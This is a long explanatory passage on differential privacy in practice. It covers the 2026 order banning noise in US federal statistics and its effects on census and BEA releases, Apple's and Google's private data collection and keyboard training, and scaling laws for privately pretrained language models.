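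Their other argument was about who should decide. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, said that finding the right balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is "inherently a policy decision". Hart, who heads the non-profit Data Foundation, told the meeting that ε had been a policy choice presented as a technical one. The history of the 2020 budget supports this. But the argument only justifies letting accountable officials choose how much protection to give, which they could have done by keeping the noise and ordering a larger ε. Jarosz and colleagues report that at least three audience members similarly objected that officials may put accuracy first but should leave the choice of method to the agency's experts.

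The Center for Renewing America, founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, had a different complaint about DP. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, quotes the Center as saying that even if the census asks about citizenship, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" under DP. Federal law already forbids the Census Bureau to reveal an individual's status, so taken literally, the Center is objecting to the law. If it wants reliable counts of citizens in small areas, coarsening is unlikely to provide them either.

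### Opposition from both sides of the 2020 dispute

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of DP, published that essay in July, and many other researchers co-signed it. They argue that the agencies adopted noise because the older methods, coarsening and suppression, worked well enough for national economic indicators but failed for detailed figures on small places and narrow industries. Noise allowed the Bureau to publish detailed workforce statistics from 2002 and a map of commuting patterns from 2008. They expect that giving up noise will mean less useful statistics, weaker protection or both.

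Desfontaines makes the same argument more strongly, predicting that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". He also suggests that some opponents of DP were angry because they could no longer reconstruct individual records from census tables. He links to demographers admitting that such reconstruction was common practice. He calls it an open secret that political operatives did it to draw favourable districts, but offers no evidence.

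Dwork and the co-signers attribute the order to political interest and say the department bypassed legally required procedures. The legal claim is less clear than they suggest. Jarosz and colleagues, who also oppose the order, note that such administrative orders are internal directives, which do not normally need a public comment period.

Data users worry most about small places. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users notes that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 people, so even county figures may be hard to publish there. The association also disputes that the order will make statistics more accurate, because rounding can introduce larger errors than modern forms of noise. It says even some critics of the 2020 method have deep concerns about the ban.

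Nathan Goldschlag, who spent nearly 17 years at the Census Bureau, agrees with the administration that data should be more precise but opposes its method. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), he says that agencies often protect confidentiality by publishing less than they could. In 2022 the Bureau proposed to round wages in a major employment survey and to withhold more information about where respondents lived. It backed down within the year after users objected. Goldschlag uses this as an example of how agencies can be too cautious, but it is also evidence that users dislike coarsening and suppression of data they need. He would rather change the confidentiality laws or the agencies' culture than take away a method that lets them publish more.

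### Finding one brewery by subtraction

Goldschlag illustrates the problem with breweries. If a county has one brewery, publishing the number of brewery workers reveals how many people that firm employs. If it has two, either owner can subtract their own number of workers from the total to learn the competitor's. The agency can withhold the number or publish it only for the whole state, but then someone planning to open a brewery learns little about the local market.

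Dwork and the co-signers extend the example to show that coarsening can also fail to protect anyone. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid revealing any single firm's figure, the agency publishes only totals that cover two firms. These include a total for the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. Suppose the totals are as follows.

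| Published total | Firms included | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-related firms, North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 42 |
| Beer-related firms, South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 65 |
| Brewing, whole county | Both breweries | 75 |
| Bottling, whole county | Both bottlers | 32 |
| Publicly owned beer-related firms | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 50 |

Adding the brewing total to the total for publicly owned firms gives 125, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend total of 65 leaves 60, which is twice the staff of the North Bend brewery, so that brewery has 30 employees. The figures for the other three firms follow by subtraction. An outsider can therefore recover all four confidential figures from totals that each looked safe. The attack on the 2010 census used the same principle on a much larger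 system of equations.

Rounding every total to the nearest ten would help, because this calculation could then be wrong by up to 7.5 employees, a quarter of the brewery's staff. The example therefore shows that grouping alone is inadequate, but it is weaker evidence against the full set of methods the order permits. However, a real release contains many overlapping totals, and each additional one can narrow the range of possible values. DP uses a privacy budget to track this. According to Hart, the Bureau has yet to say what method will replace this accounting.

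Suppressed figures can also sometimes be recovered by subtraction. *Noise Infusion at BEA* (Bockrath and Yorgason, 2026) gives the example of a table row with a total of 860 and cells of 200, 440 and 220. If BEA withheld only the 200, anyone could recover it by subtracting the other two cells from the total. To protect that one figure, BEA has to withhold three more cells, one in the same row, one in the same column, and another to protect those two. Choosing the extra cells takes BEA a lot of work, partly by hand, and the paper acknowledges that the process is "not immune from error".

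### BEA abandons its plan

Bockrath and Yorgason published their paper in April 2026 to explain why BEA was about to replace suppression with noise. BEA would start with the statistics on new foreign direct investment, due on June 10. A few very large deals dominate these figures, so BEA had to withhold many cells.

The planned method was simpler than DP, with no ε and no formal guarantee. BEA would multiply each firm's reported values by a random factor before adding them up. The changes would largely cancel out in a total with many contributors, but would have more effect on a total dominated by one firm, where the protection is needed. BEA could then publish every cell. The authors say BEA had stayed with older methods partly because formal ones are hard to apply when a few firms account for most of a total. They expected the noise to make the statistics more useful without weakening protection,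 and wrote that aggregation on its own is "rarely a viable approach".

The order came six days before the release. In a notice explaining its choice of method, BEA says it "was poised to go that route" but that the order does not allow noise. It used aggregation and rounding instead, and says this lets it publish more data while protecting the firms. BEA presumably means more data than with suppression, which leaves gaps in the tables. It does not say whether the tables are as detailed as they would have been with noise, and its own staff had expected noise to make more detailed tables possible.

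So an order prompted largely by complaints about DP in the census also stopped an agency that had decided against DP. It also affects County Business Patterns, the Bureau's statistics on local employers, which has used simple multiplicative noise for years. The Bureau is now looking for alternatives. Another set of employment statistics will keep its noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their agreements to supply the data.

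### The delayed survey

The American Community Survey is the Bureau's main source of local figures on income, housing, education and dozens of other topics. On August 4 the Bureau announced that it could not yet give a release date for the survey's 2025 one-year estimates because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. North Carolina's budget office, NC OSBM (2026), warned that the policy could make local data less timely, useful and detailed. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on September 4 asking his department to resolve the problem. The signatories included the national associations of counties and home builders, the National Congress of American Indians and the audience-measurement company Nielsen.

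The estimates came out on October 29, about seven weeks later than in recent years. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), from the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of tables with small cells against the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had published less. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic predictions. But the one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few supplementary tables, and larger populations are easier to protect without noise. The comparison also cannot show whether the people in the tables are as well protected as before.

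The five-year estimates, which combine five years of answers to cover much smaller places, will be a harder test of the policy. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the 2021–2025 estimates in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Targets January 2027 for 2021-2025 ACS 5-Year Estimates* (2026) reports that the Bureau will provide details and guidance at publication. Those estimates will be only a partial test, because the Bureau protected four of the five years under the old rules. Jarosz and colleagues say the first five-year release entirely without noise will be the one for 2029.

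### The 2030 census

The 2030 census is the hardest case because it needs figures for every block. Bureau leaders warned in August that the last redistricting file without added noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no counts of the voting-age population, and block figures for only some areas. Jarosz and colleagues expect the 2030 file to have less detail as well. They also report that leaked plans for 2030 use the order to justify dropping questions about race and ethnicity. The Bureau intends to release demonstration data in mid-2027 and invite comments before it chooses a method.

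Congress has not reversed the order. Brookings' *What's the noise?* describes a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether the department had enough technical evidence for the policy and had consulted enough experts.

The order states that it does not override any law, and Cook told the August meeting that the Bureau's interpretation of its confidentiality duty had not changed. The Bureau still cannot legally publish tables from which someone could reconstruct and identify individual answers. TopDown had largely prevented this in the Bureau's own tests, but many people who had to work with its errors never accepted them. Their complaints gave the department a reason to withdraw the method, although many data users now oppose the ban. In 2030 the Bureau must meet the same legal duty without TopDown.

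## Apple's and Google's phones: private data collection and private keyboard models

Apple and Google both want to know what people type because it is the best guide to which words and emoji a keyboard should suggest. Apple has used local differential privacy (DP) for this since 2016, meaning each device adds noise to its data before sending it. Google trains its keyboard's language models with central DP, which adds noise to the combined contributions of thousands of phones. Unlike the Census Bureau, neither company had to set its privacy budget in public, and outsiders first learned Apple's by reverse-engineering its software.

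### How an iPhone reports an emoji

Randomized response, the survey method with two coin tosses from the first section, handles yes-or-no questions. Apple extends it to emoji reports, which have 2,600 possible answers. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes what happens after a user who has opted in types an emoji.

1. The phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random. Each function assigns every emoji to one of 1,024 positions.
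2. It writes a row of 1,024 bits, with a 1 at the emoji's position and a 0 everywhere else.
3. It flips each bit independently with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1). Apple uses ε = 4, so this is 11.9%.
4. It later sends the row and the number of the hash function to Apple, without a device identifier.

The emoji's own position is still 1 with probability 88.1%, but about 122 of the other bits have also become 1. Someone who sees the report can narrow the 2,600 emoji to roughly 310 that match it, and the real one may not be among them. Typing a different emoji would have changed only two bits of the original row. Each bit can change the probability of a given report by a factor of at most e², so together they can change it by at most e⁴, or about 55.

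Apple's server then corrects for the flips. Suppose a million phones report and 1,000 of them sent a certain emoji. On average, 881 of those 1,000 reports have a 1 at the emoji's position, as do about 119,084 of the others, for a total of 119,965. The server subtracts the 119,203 expected from flips alone and divides the remainder by 0.762, the difference between 88.1% and 11.9%. This gives 1,000 on average, but a single estimate has an error with a standard deviation of about 425. The table shows how this error changes with the number of phones, ignoring the small extra error from emoji that share a position.

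| Phones reporting | Phones that sent an emoji with a 0.1% share | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 43 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 425 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 4,255 |

With 10,000 phones, Apple cannot detect the emoji. With a million, its estimated count is hard to distinguish from the highest estimate that noise produces for an unused emoji. With 100 million, the estimate is accurate to about 4%. This is why local DP needs millions of users. Lowering ε to 1 would make the phones flip 38% of the bits, and Apple would need about 22 times as many reports for the same accuracy.

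Apple says its system covers hundreds of millions of users. It uses a one-bit version of the method to find which of 250,000 web domains drain the battery or use too much memory. Apple has no list of candidates for new words, so each phone also sends a noisy fragment of a word with a short tag that lets the server join fragments of the same word. Apple found "wyd" and "Despacito" this way, as well as words missing their last letter, such as "lov". It concluded that people were accidentally hitting the leftmost suggestion when they reached for the keyboard's top row.

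### The 2017 audit and Apple's reply

Apple announced its private data collection system in 2016 without publishing ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, determined its value by decompiling the code, reading the configuration files and watching the database of noisy records on a Mac. They found an ε of only 1 or 2 for each item, but the software could send several items a day.

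| Type of data | ε per item | Items per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The allowance renewed every day with no lifetime limit, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then send 20 emoji reports within two days. The links feature did not yet work on the Mac, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On iOS 10, which allowed one new word a day, the maximum was 14 a day, which could add up to 420 over a month.

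Tang and colleagues also found that Apple could change these settings without users' knowledge. A minor macOS update doubled the allowance for new words, and a test version of iOS 11 raised the daily total by at least 29. Google gave an ε of 2 in most cases for its own local system in Chrome, with a lifetime ceiling of 8 or 9, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, said of Apple's figures that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee", according to 9to5Mac.

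Apple disputed many of the findings. According to AppleInsider, Apple objected that the researchers had added up the ε values of all data types, assuming that someone could piece the records together. Apple said it keeps no IP addresses and limits how long it stores the data. According to Wired, Apple also stressed that users have to opt in and disputed how far it can link data to a particular person.

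Adding up the values describes a worst case, in which someone can tell which reports came from the same phone. If a user sends the same emoji in ten reports, that observer can usually identify it, because the right emoji will match about nine of the reports, while a wrong one will match about one on average. Apple prevents this by discarding the information that connects the reports. But users then have to trust Apple to discard it, and local DP was supposed to make such trust unnecessary. Tang and colleagues did not establish how much protection this unlinking adds, leaving that to future work.

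Andrea Gadotti and three colleagues at Imperial College London later modelled an attacker who holds a user's noisy reports from several collections and sorts the possible answers into pools. Brogan explains in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* that such an attacker could infer which skin tone a person prefers for emoji, or their political leaning. The attacker doesn't need to recover any single report, because a consistent preference is detectable across the reports despite the noise.

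Apple has since published its settings in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which lists an ε of 4 per report for most features and 2 for the types of health data that users edit. Each feature may send one or two reports a day, and Apple keeps the data for up to 18 months. If the limits apply to each feature separately, the total ε is 38 a day, more than twice what the audit found. Some of that increase comes from a difference in how ε is calculated. The audit found a setting of 2 for new words, but Apple's formula gives ε = 4 for the same rate of flipping, and a report file that Tang and colleagues reproduced also lists 4.

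Apple's published descriptions are inconsistent. The overview gives the probability of flipping each bit as 1/(e^ε + 1), whereas the technical article has ε/2 in the exponent. If the overview were right, the ε for a whole emoji report would be 8 instead of 4. The overview is probably a simplification, but a reader can't confirm this without inspecting the code.

### Apple's AI features

In 2025 Apple described how it uses DP to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. One of them, Genmoji, draws a new emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". To find out which descriptions are popular, Apple asks randomly chosen phones whether a certain fragment of text has appeared on them. Each phone sends back either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before it becomes visible.

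This doesn't work for whole emails, because hardly any two are alike. Apple has a language model write a large set of artificial emails, such as an invitation to play tennis. It converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the email's topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones whose owners have opted in. Each phone compares them with a few recent emails and reports the closest one under DP. Apple learns which artificial emails are most typical, makes variations on them and uses the results to train and test features such as email summaries.

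Here DP protects a choice from a list that Apple wrote, a much easier task than protecting the training of a language model on the emails themselves. Apple says it does not train its foundation models, the large models behind these features, on users' private data. It doesn't give an ε for either method in its account. A threshold of "hundreds of people" is easier to understand than ε, but users can't work out from it how much their phone's answer could reveal.

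### Federated learning at Google

Google trains the small language models in its phone keyboard, Gboard, on what people type. These models run on the phone and suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. Since 2017 Google has used federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends back only the changes to the parameters. Google added formal DP guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

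Federated learning gives little protection on its own, because the model updates a phone sends depend on the words its user typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words from updates to Gboard's next-word model with high accuracy, and could often put them back in order. Adding modest noise on the phone did not prevent this.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google added a differential privacy (DP) guarantee to its keyboard models. In each round, at least 6,500 phones train the current model on their own text. Each phone clips its total change to a fixed maximum length, and the server adds the changes together, adds noise and updates the model. The privacy unit is a device because the clipping covers everything a phone contributes in that round. This is user-level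 DP for someone with only one device.

Google's keyboard models are tiny, with a single recurrent layer and between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters, depending on whether the vocabulary has about 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 words. Google first trains them on public web pages, which saves about 1,000 rounds of private training.

The large groups of phones allow strong privacy with little loss of accuracy, as large batches do in DP-SGD. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The ratio of noise to group size was nearly the same in both settings, and so was the accuracy, but the second setting gave far stronger privacy.

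### Correlated noise in place of random sampling

Google can't draw the random batches that DP-SGD's accounting requires, because phones take part only when they are charging and on an unmetered connection. The server doesn't control which phones are available, and a phone that charges every night is available more often than one that doesn't. For this reason, an earlier Gboard model trained with a version of DP-SGD had no formal privacy guarantee.

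Google switched to DP-FTRL (differentially private "follow the regularized leader"), whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on sampling. It relies on the fact that the model after any round is essentially the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, so what matters is the noise in that sum. If every update had independent noise of size 1, the sum after 1,024 rounds would have noise of size √1,024, or 32.

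DP-FTRL instead draws noise once for each block of 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 1,024 rounds. The sum of the first 13 rounds consists of blocks of eight, four and one, so it contains three draws of noise rather than the 13 that independent noise would give. A sum over the first 1,024 rounds or fewer contains at most ten draws. One phone's update belongs to 11 blocks, one of each size, so each draw has to be √11 times as large to protect the update equally well. The total noise is then at most √(10 × 11), or about 10.5, which is a third of what independent noise would give over 1,024 rounds. In the individual updates, part of the noise added in one round is removed in a later one.

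In exchange, Google has to limit how often each phone takes part and how soon it can take part again. After a phone contributes, a timer keeps it out for a set period. For the Spanish model in Spain, Google lengthened the timer from one day to six, which raised the minimum gap between a phone's turns from 313 rounds to 526. The privacy loss, measured in ρ as the Census Bureau also did, fell from 0.81 to 0.35. Predictions became slightly more accurate, helped by public pretraining.

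The table shows some of the next-word models that Xu and colleagues tested on live users. Its ε values use the same conversion as the census figures, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the word the user finally entered, and is reported relative to the model previously in use.

| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | ρ | ε | Change in accuracy | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
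| German, Germany | 3.2 million | 930 | 0.48 | 7.1 | +12.5% | Simple word counts |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 530 | 1.86 | 15.0 | +7.8% | Simple word counts |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.2 million | 1,900 | 0.35 | 6.0 | +0.5% | Neural, with DP |
| English, US | 13 million | 2,800 | 1.31 | 12.3 | +0.1% | Neural, no DP |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 0.45 | 6.9 | +0.3% | Neural, no DP |

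The large gains came from replacing simple word counts with neural networks. Only the last two rows really test the effect of DP, and they show almost no loss, although American users picked the new model's suggestions 0.4% less often. With the models that rank corrections, which had ε between 5.1 and 9.6, users changed 0.7% to 2% fewer words and typed 0.3% to 0.8% faster than before.

Smaller populations get weaker protection because the same phones have to take part again sooner. Portugal had fewer than a million phones, and each round used 6,500 of them. The Portuguese model has the highest ε in the table even though it trained for the fewest rounds.

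Xu and colleagues point out that all their models have a smaller ρ than the 2020 census. But the census figure covers a whole release, whereas one phone may contribute to several Gboard models. For a German phone that helped train both the next-word model and the correction model, the combined ρ is up to 1.37, or an ε of about 12.6, and retraining increases it further. Google also left out the privacy loss from tuning the settings, which it considered modest.

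The guarantee also assumed that Google's server, which added the noise, worked as Google said. Users could inspect the software on their phones with a lot of effort, but not the software on the server. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation can hide individual updates from the server and reveal only their sum, but it slowed training, and Google used it for only two of these models.

### The October 2026 system

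On October 2, 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system designed to remove that need for trust. It relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas in server processors that hide data even from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. The paper of the same name by Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describes how the system works.

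1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, together with an access policy that lists which programs may use the data.
2. The phone checks that the policy and the software of the key service, which manages the encryption keys, are both in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training text, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. The key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to programs named in the policy.
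5. The program trains the model on the servers with DP and releases only the noisy results.

This reverses the original idea of federated learning, which *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) still described as a way of "keeping the raw training data on each user's device". Now the text leaves the phone, and the user depends on encryption and on the program in the log. But the phone no longer has to do any demanding computation, and the server can use each contribution whenever it needs it.

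Device coverage improved the most. For a Japanese model, the old system ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. It also treated all uploads equally, whereas the old system favoured phones that were often available or available at quiet times.

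Having all the uploads in advance also reduces the noise, because the program can space out each phone's turns as widely as possible instead of relying on a timer. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of turns per phone fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between turns grew from 561 rounds to 1,822. To reach ρ = 0.232, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, compared with 5.16 for the new one.

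Google tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Training took three weeks, compared with two months for the model then in use, and ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. The paper calls this a threefold smaller privacy budget, but ε fell from about 8.3 to 4.7. Typing speed and the share of words users corrected did not measurably change. Daly and colleagues write in their abstract that models became more accurate, but this test shows equal quality at stronger privacy. Google could instead have kept the old budget and used less noise.

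### What outsiders can check

Anyone, even without a participating phone, can read the training program in the public log, see where it clips and adds noise, and rebuild the server software from source code to confirm that it matches the published fingerprint. Google had earlier used a related system to discover new words in Gboard. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that outsiders could detect any subversion of that system's privacy properties, provided the hardware works correctly.

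That condition matters because, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge, current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. An attacker may infer something about the data from side channels, such as the timing of a computation. Google may also keep secret some of the code that prepares each user's data, although auditors can check that this code handles each user separately and so cannot affect the guarantee.

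Protected hardware also doesn't stop a dishonest operator from controlling a program's inputs or restarting it from an old state. *DIST-FL* (2026) shows that such an operator can corrupt existing federated systems in both ways. Restarting is especially dangerous for DP because running the same round twice with fresh noise lets the operator average some of the noise away. Google's key service therefore records how far training has progressed. If a program that publishes a model every ten rounds fails in round 206, it can resume from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier. Manipulating which phones contribute seems to threaten the model's quality more than privacy, as long as the program still adds the noise and limits how often each phone contributes.

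The system is still far from the scale of large language models. Google has trained models of up to 10 million parameters with it, on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected hardware and faster communication between machines.

### How the companies choose and disclose ε

Apple says it bases ε on the sensitivity of each kind of data and tries to keep ε small while still collecting enough to improve its features. At Google, Xu and colleagues recommend first choosing the most noise that still meets the accuracy target in simulations on public data, then enlarging the groups of phones and increasing the noise in proportion until the guarantee reaches the privacy target. Like the Census Bureau, both companies base much of their choice on usefulness, but unlike the bureau, they gave their users no demonstration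 data and no chance to comment.

| | Apple, published settings | Google, 2023 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the noise enters | On the phone | On Google's server | In protected server hardware |
| Privacy unit | One report | One device, for one model | One device, for one model |
| Stated budget | ε of 2 or 4 per report | ρ of 0.25 to 1.86 | ρ of 0.215 in the live test |
| Limit over time | One or two reports a day per feature | None across models | None across models |
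| User's choice | Opt in | Opt out | Opt out |
| What outsiders can check | Software and reports on the device | Software on the device | Server software as well |

Apple's ε of 4 covers a single report, while Google's figures, most of which are larger, cover everything a device contributes to a model over weeks of training. Apple's number would be more reassuring only to a user who sent very few reports or who trusted Apple not to link them.

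For *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* (2019), Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed practitioners and found no agreement on how to choose ε. They proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in which organisations would record their ε values and the reasoning behind them, so that others could learn from their choices and critics could challenge poor ones. Tang and colleagues had already cited an earlier version of the idea in their audit of Apple.

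*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published in 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a guarantee as a pyramid with ε and the privacy unit at the top. These depend on a correct algorithm, and the base consists of security, access controls and the question of whom the user has to trust. Apple did not provide even the top of the pyramid at its 2016 launch. Its later documents give ε, but for a unit so small that ε is a poor measure of how well a regular user is protected. Google's 2023 paper covers the top much more completely but relies on trust at the base, which outsiders can inspect in the 2026 system.

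NIST's guidelines help people evaluate a claim but don't require companies to publish one, and Apple's account of its AI features, published the same year, gave no ε. The two companies' published figures also don't include a total for one person across all features, models and years. Because privacy losses add up under composition, that total is the relevant number for someone who has used the same keyboard for a decade.

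## Google's scaling laws: the compute and data that private pretraining needs

Google's private keyboard models have ten million parameters or fewer. A developer who wants to train a much larger language model with differential privacy (DP) has to decide beforehand how large to make it and how long to train it, because trial and error at full size costs too much. Developers who train without DP make these decisions using scaling laws, which are formulas or fitted curves that predict a model's loss from the resources used in training. They fit a scaling law to many small runs and use it to plan a large one.

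The loss here is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. A loss of 3.7 means a typical probability of about 2.5%, and a loss of 1.7 means about 18%. The best-known scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

L = E + a/M^α + b/D^β.

L is the loss, M is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the runs, including E, the loss that remains however large M and D become. Training takes about 6 × M × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter.

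DP adds two quantities that this formula lacks: the privacy budget ε and the number N of people who contribute data. McKenna and colleagues measured how both interact with compute.

### Training first, computing ε afterwards

The researchers trained models from Google's BERT family, which learn to fill in words masked out of a passage. The models had 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, and the training text was 3.3 billion words, cut into sequences of 512 tokens. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences and lasted up to 128,000 steps. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios, each half the one before, from 1/64 down to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and also trained models without noise for comparison.

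None of these runs had a target ε. The researchers assumed that the noise-batch ratio largely determines how well a model learns, whatever combination of noise and batch size produces it. Under that assumption, a run with 1,024 sequences per batch and a ratio of 10⁻⁶ can stand in for one with 500,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.5, which would need nearly 500 times as much compute.

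1. Fix the compute, ε and N.
2. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use exactly this much compute.
3. For each combination, have the privacy accountant calculate the least noise that achieves ε, and divide it by the batch size.
4. Look up the predicted loss for that model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.
5. Choose the combination with the lowest loss.

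The lookup in step 4 interpolates between smoothed measurements from the runs. To predict loss beyond 128,000 steps, it extends each loss curve with the formula E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps. The researchers also tried to write the whole law as one formula. Their first version added a simple noise term to Hoffmann's equation, but it predicted the loss badly at high noise because the loss follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases. A second version with such a curve fits better. Its noise term grows as M^0.07, where M is the model size, so at the same noise-batch ratio the term is about 17% larger for a model ten times the size.

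### Small models and very long training

With data from 100 million people and 10²² operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. The formula for compute implies that the private model would process about 17 trillion tokens (170,000 per parameter), compared with about 170 billion (17 per parameter) for the non-private model.

Smaller models do better under DP partly because the signal makes up more of each update in narrower layers. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, making a layer four times as wide halves the signal's share when noise dominates. A smaller model also leaves more compute for larger batches and more steps.

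For ε between 1 and 10, good ratios usually lie between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter, and they increase with compute. At a fixed compute budget, these ratios imply models about 7 to 70 times smaller than the usual ratio of 20 does, though McKenna and colleagues put the range at 10 to 50 times. Privacy may not account for the whole difference, because their runs without noise also did best with more than 20 tokens per parameter. They attribute this to a batch size that is inefficiently large for ordinary training.

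Relaxing ε changes the best ratio surprisingly little. With 10 million people, the ratio at ε = 1,000 behaves more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio without privacy, even though ε = 1,000 gives almost no formal protection. One reason is that the required noise falls more slowly than ε rises. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the conversion formula in the census section implies that raising ε from 1 to 1,000 reduces the noise by a factor of at most about 240. A developer therefore cannot avoid most of the drawbacks of private training by choosing an ε too large to give much protection.

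Planning a private training run with the ordinary scaling law wastes a lot of compute. The researchers compared three fixed configurations that each used 10¹⁹ operations and data from 10 million people. The first, with 335 million parameters and a batch size of 1,295, was close to what the ordinary law recommends, and it did very badly at most values of ε. The others used smaller models and larger batches. A run planned with the private scaling law matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute, and could match the 335-million-parameter model with less than a hundredth.

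Many combinations come within 1% of the lowest loss, so a developer can choose one with a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, or one that is less vulnerable to membership inference attacks. In calculations with ε fixed at 8, changing the batch size greatly changed how well such an attack could do, sometimes with almost no effect on the loss. This can happen because a single pair of ε and δ does not fully describe the privacy of a training run. McKenna and colleagues recommend reporting the difference in vulnerability alongside ε.

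### Where more compute stops helping

Without privacy, more compute keeps lowering the loss as long as the developer can find more text, but under DP with ε and N fixed, the loss eventually stops falling. The table gives the researchers' estimates of where this happens and the best configuration at that point.

| People | ε | Operations at saturation | Loss | Parameters | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
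| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.89 | 4.6 million | 8,200 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.73 | 17 million | 78,000 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.26 | 130 million | 220,000 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 1.36 | 330 million | 880,000 |
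| 1 billion | 16 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.22 | 330 million | 880,000 |

For 100 million people at ε = 1, the paper gives two figures for the amount of compute beyond which adding more gains almost nothing. The main text gives about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters, while the appendix gives the 5.2 × 10²¹ in the table. The curve may bend near the lower figure and flatten near the higher one, but the paper does not explain the difference, so the location of the plateau is uncertain by a factor of about 50.

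The 10-million-person run at ε = 64 and the 100-million-person run at ε = 4 reach the same loss with the same configuration, so having ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as raising ε sixteenfold. This nearly matches the conversion formula, under which raising ε from 4 to 64 permits about 11 times less noise. A company that can collect more data can offer much stronger privacy at the same quality.

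The loss levels off because, as the first section showed, larger batches lower the noise-batch ratio only to a floor set by N, ε and the number of steps. With small batches, the ratio stays above this floor. Each step still needs enough noise to hide the people whose data it uses, so the noise multiplier σ seldom falls far below 1 and the ratio is roughly 1/B. The next table gives approximate values for 16,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁸.

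| People | ε | Lowest possible noise-batch ratio | Batch size that gives this ratio at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 130,000 |
| 100 million | 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 million |
| 1 billion | 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million |

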